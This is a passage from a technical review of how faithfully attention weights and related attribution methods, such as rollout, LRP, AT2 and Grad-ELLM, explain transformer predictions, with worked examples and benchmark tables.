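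Here $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys, $W_\ell$ is the output layer, $q$ is the query and $d$ is the dimension of the keys. The first term is the word's effect through its content, with its attention weight held fixed. The second is its effect through the attention weights, since changing a word also changes how much attention it gets. This second term contains the same difference between a token's value and the average that appears in the table above.

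The attention weight is a factor in both terms, as it was in the encoders without mixing, but it doesn't depend on the output layer. If $W_\ell v_t$ is zero, the output layer discards the word's content, but a heatmap can still show the word in the strongest colour.

Lopardo and colleagues also analysed LIME, a method that hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts, a word's LIME score is roughly proportional to

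$$W_\ell\left(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_t^{\varnothing} v_t^{\varnothing}\right)$$

where $\varnothing$ marks the weight and value that a stand-in for an unknown word would have in the same place. LIME therefore includes the output layer and gives each word a sign, but it measures importance relative to the stand-in. If the stand-in would contribute as much as the word, the score is near zero.

Lopardo and colleagues concluded that gradients and LIME capture more than attention does. In one of their examples, a sentiment model reads "attention based explanations are popular but questionable", and only attention, of the methods they compared, ranks "popular" first. Their formulas support the conclusion for one layer, but don't show how well any of these methods works in a deep model.

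### Gradients and attention in language models

Huang and Chan adapted the product of attention and gradient to models that generate text. If a layer's attention output is $o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$ and $\ell$ is the raw score of the next token, their method, Grad-ELLM, gives input token $i$ the score

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_i \sum_c \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_c}\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

The sum over the vector's entries $c$ equals the gradient of $\ell$ with respect to $\lambda_i$, so each score is attention times gradient, with negative values set to zero. Huang and Chan also replaced the softmax weights with query-key similarities rescaled to range from 0 to 1, which makes the scores less peaked. They then combined the results across layers.

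The Grad-ELLM paper compares its method with eight others on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using its own test, which blanks words at random but keeps the same expected share of the text for every method. This control matters because in the uncorrected test on film reviews, random scores beat attention at identifying words worth keeping, 0.132 to 0.052, but kept 80 tokens on average while attention kept 17.

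The table gives corrected averages over five datasets. Higher is better, and each cell shows the lower-scoring model first.

| Method | Effect of removing important words | Output preserved by keeping them |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.51 and 0.77 | 0.46 and 0.49 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.52 and 0.92 | 0.45 and 0.49 |
| Input × gradient | 0.49 and 0.88 | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Random scores | 0.50 and 0.78 | 0.37 and 0.43 |

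Grad-ELLM has the best average for removal in both models, but its large lead in one of them comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Without BoolQ, raw attention averages 0.57 in that model and Grad-ELLM averages 0.55. No method is clearly best at identifying words worth keeping. Most methods beat random scores only when the expected share of words is above about half, so they are poor at finding a small set of decisive words. The gradient correction clearly helps in small classifiers, but these results give much weaker support for it in language models.

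### Attention rollout

Attention times gradient at one layer still treats a position as if it stood for its own word. Attention rollout addresses mixing instead, by tracing weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, averaged each layer's weights over its heads to get a matrix $W_\ell$, added the residual connection, and multiplied the layers together:

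$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents what each position keeps from the previous layer.

Take the earlier two-layer example, in which C makes the prediction and gives A only 2% of its weight, while B gives A 80% in layer 1. After averaging with the identity, C's weights on A, B and itself become 0.01, 0.25 and 0.74, B's become 0.40 on A and 0.60 on itself, and A's weight on itself stays at 1. The rollout score of A is then

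$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.40 + 0.74 \times 0.01 \approx 0.12$$

This matches the 12% found earlier by adding up the routes. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from each input to the output. A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe.

| Token | C's weight in the last layer | Rollout | Flow |
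|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Rollout gives the residual connection a fixed weight of one half, which has a large effect. Without it, A's score would be 0.43. Rollout uses the same weight everywhere, but in a real model the residual stream may dominate at one position and matter little at another.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and ranked the words by how much this affected the prediction. In the last layer, this ranking had a correlation of 0.29 with raw attention, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. The correlation with raw attention was 0.69 in the first layer, perhaps because little information from different words had been mixed by then.

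The improvement did not carry over well to pretrained models. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout omits the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, so it tracks only where information could have gone. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats its results as describing how information moves through attention, not how the hidden vectors change.

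Rollout also does not account for which output one wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout's map does not depend on which class scores highest, so the same map would have to explain both a "positive" and a "negative" prediction.

Abnar and Zuidema anticipated a further problem with left-to-right models. Every later position can attend to the early tokens, so rollout favours those tokens unless corrected. *AtMan* (2023) tested an adapted rollout on such models. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that changes the attention to each input and measures the effect on the output.

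### Relevance propagation with attention held constant

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the model's output score backwards through the network. Each step divides the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same. Unlike rollout, it goes through the value vectors and the feed-forward networks.

Relevance is hard to divide within an attention head because each contribution is the product of a weight and a value. One rule, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to each factor and passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Another, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values. In the three-token example, CP-LRP assigns the tokens' values 0.07, 0.40 and −0.10. AttnLRP assigns each value half as much and passes the rest back through the weights.

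*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared both rules with leave-one-out effects in BERT. In the last two columns of the table, higher scores mean that a ranking better separates important from unimportant words when one removes them cumulatively.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Same, IMDB | Removal score, SST | Same, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
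| Attention held constant (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Relevance split (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

You et al. held attention constant in one of the 12 layers at a time on SST. This helped most in the middle and late layers, with the largest gains around layers 6 and 10. In earlier layers, splitting the relevance could work better.

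AttnLRP estimates how attention weights change from the slope of the softmax at the original scores. Removing a word is a large step, so this estimate can be inaccurate. In the later layers, ignoring the changes in attention gave a better match, apparently because the estimate was so poor.

The splitting rule can also give different answers for the same function. Suppose a model multiplies 2, 3 and 4. If it first multiplies 2 by 3, the rule assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three inputs. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the rule assigns 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

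You et al. used leave-one-out as their reference, but the last row of the table gives reason to doubt it. On IMDB, both relevance rules separated the words much better than leave-one-out did, probably because long reviews repeat their evidence. A higher correlation with leave-one-out is therefore only partial evidence of faithfulness.

Because CP-LRP holds attention weights constant, it also misses any influence that words have on the output through those weights. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, a review's sentiment affected the output largely by determining which meaningless letter the model attended to. CP-LRP would credit that letter and give no credit to the words that led the model to attend to it.

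### Learning which heads to use

A map averaged over heads treats them all as equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learned a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. If $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that a head gives to part $i$ of the input while the model writes its response, the score of that part is

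$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i)$$

Suppose one attention head gives sentence A a weight of 0.6 and sentence B 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average ranks B first, by 0.45 to 0.35. If experience shows that the first head should have a coefficient of 2 and the second 0.1, the weighted sum ranks A first, by 1.21 to 0.28.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from real interventions. In each of 2,000 examples, they made 32 random selections of tokens to hide, giving each token a probability of one half, and blocked attention to the selected tokens in all layers and heads. They recorded how likely the model still was to produce its original response, then chose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens tracked these probabilities as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but explaining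 a new response afterwards takes less time than a single run.

Random removals handle repeated evidence better than leave-one-out. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.9 if the input contains at least one of two sentences and 0.1 if it contains neither. Removing either sentence alone doesn't change the probability, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. A linear model fitted to all four combinations of keeping and removing the sentences gives each a score of 0.4. It correctly predicts a fall of 0.8 when both are removed, but wrongly predicts a fall of 0.4 when only one is.

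Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method, AT2, on three language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. On new examples, they compared the predicted and actual effects of removing random parts, and measured how far the response's probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring parts. AT2 beat averaged attention and gradients, and did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each example, which needs at least 32 extra runs per example. Averaged attention did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini, where AT2 still worked well.

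This is strong evidence that attention weights contain usable information about causal effect, even in a model whose averaged heatmap is misleading. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked almost as well as those learned from the task itself. But AT2 uses the same coefficient for a head in every text and doesn't account for the information the head carries in that text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that AT2 can't represent interactions between tokens. A model choosing between "cat" and "dog" may attend to evidence for both, and AT2 can't identify which evidence supported the word the model produced.

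Both tests are based on the probability of the original response. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that such measures do not directly test whether the answer is correct. This is not a problem for explaining the model, but it matters if a reader treats the highlighted sentences as proof that the answer is right.

#### When the better map is less faithful

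A recent successor to AT2 is meant for that second reader. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers built from language models that choose among fixed options without writing any text. They trained a linear formula to predict leave-one-out effects from attention at the final position and a few positions before it. They then measured, on 3,279 questions, how often the top-ranked passage matched evidence that people had marked.

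The formula was trained only on leave-one-out effects, but it matched the human evidence better than leave-one-out did in 20 of 24 models. It also found relevant passages when the classifier's answer was wrong. When the researchers inserted a wrong or meaningless proposed answer into financial questions, the formula's results barely changed, while leave-one-out's results sometimes fell by 60% or more.

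These properties are good in a tool that finds evidence but suspicious in an explanation of the model, because a wrong answer may have come from the wrong passage. Cheng and colleagues say explicitly that they want the evidence relevant to the question, regardless of what influenced the prediction. So although their formula also beat AT2, the comparison doesn't show which of the two is more faithful.

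### Training on human rationales

The remaining remedies change the model. In one, people mark the words, called rationales, that justify each label, and training penalises the model for attending to other words.

In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), Zhong, Shao and McKeown trained the attention of a model that identifies the sentiment one named party expresses towards another. This raised performance by 4 to 8 points. They found the trained attention faithful on one corpus but not on MPQA, a collection of news articles annotated for opinions.

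A mixed result is expected because rationales constrain the attention weights but not the vectors being weighted. The model can put its attention on "superb" while the encoder fills that position with information from the rest of the review. The penalty may discourage the model from bypassing attention, but it doesn't block any of the ways to do so. Better agreement with the annotators can't show whether the trained attention is faithful, since training directly rewards that agreement.

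### Keeping each vector close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder went after mixing itself, with what they call a word-level objective. One version adds a penalty for the distance between each encoder vector $h_t$ and the embedding $x_t$ of its own word:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - x_t \rVert^2$$

Another makes the model recover hidden words from the encoder's vectors, which also requires each vector to retain information about its own word.

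In the "not good" example, the encoder added the −3 of "not" to the 1 of "good", so the model hardly had to attend to "not" itself. If the penalty keeps the vector for "good" at 1, the output is negative only when

$$-3\alpha_{\text{not}} + (1 - \alpha_{\text{not}}) < 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \alpha_{\text{not}} > 0.25$$

The model now has to attend to "not" to use it. But a very strong penalty would remove all context, which some tasks need. Tutek and Šnajder intervened on their models by altering the attention weights, which tests the dependence claim more than the ranking of words.

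Mohankumar and colleagues addressed the same problem less directly, by penalizing similar vectors. This makes the vectors differ from one another but doesn't tie any of them to its own word. The penalty usually reduced accuracy only slightly, and their tests included interventions.

### Scaling words and sparse weights

Chrysostomou and Aletras took up the value vectors in 2021, in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*. Their models learn how much each word matters to the task in general, regardless of context, and multiply its attention weight by that number. In the simplest version, a learned vector $u$ gives

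$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t\, (u \cdot x_t)\, h_t$$

and the explanation is the product $\alpha_t (u \cdot x_t)$. If the three tokens had identical vectors of 1 and scaling factors of 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0, this product would equal their contributions exactly.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the method by erasure, checking whether removing the top-weighted word changed the decision and how many words they had to remove to change it. The scaled weights did better than ordinary ones across five encoders and five datasets, without a loss of predictive performance. But the method does not address mixing, and it gives a word such as "sick" the same factor whether a review uses it as praise or as criticism.

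Sparse attention changes the weights rather than the vectors they multiply. It replaces softmax with a function, such as sparsemax, that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The sparsemax weights are easier to read in a heatmap, and the third position adds no information directly to the weighted average.

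Information about the third word can still pass indirectly, because the encoder may have copied it into the first two vectors. On three classification tasks, Meister and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the words and the vectors at the same positions, with or without sparse attention. They could not trace the few weighted vectors back to an equally small set of influential words, and concluded that sparsity may even make attention less useful for understanding a model.

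### Building the explanation into the model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026, goes further and redesigns the whole training process. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in masked tokens, with the masked share varying from none to all. It therefore learns to treat the mask token as "no information here", so replacing a word with that token no longer gives the model an unfamiliar input.

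This repairs the erasure test, but the model's explanations come from gradients rather than attention weights. The researchers score each input word by averaging the gradient along a path from the mask's embedding to the word's embedding. Training covers both ends of that path but not the points in between, which are mixtures of a mask and a word, so the gradients there may still be misleading. Masking a word is now a fair test, so researchers can check the scores directly against it.

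A second kind of explanation comes just before the output. The model splits its final vector into parts for more than 33,000 named concepts, a larger set of unnamed ones, and a remainder. Because the last step is linear, the raw score of a token is an exact sum:

$$\ell_y = \underbrace{\hat{k} \cdot W_y}_{\text{named concepts}} + \underbrace{\hat{u} \cdot W_y}_{\text{unnamed concepts}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon \cdot W_y}_{\text{remainder}}$$

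If a sports concept contributes 2.0 to a score of 3.0, deleting that contribution and keeping the rest leaves exactly 1.0. The arithmetic guarantees this effect, but people have to judge whether "sports" is the right name for the concept, and the researchers ran a study with people to check their labels. The sum also doesn't show which input words activated the concept, because that happened in the layers below, where attention mixes information as in any other transformer.

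The concept parts account for 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Some of that gap may be due to the shorter training, so it doesn't cleanly measure how much the explanations reduce performance. In smaller models trained for comparison, adding the concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.
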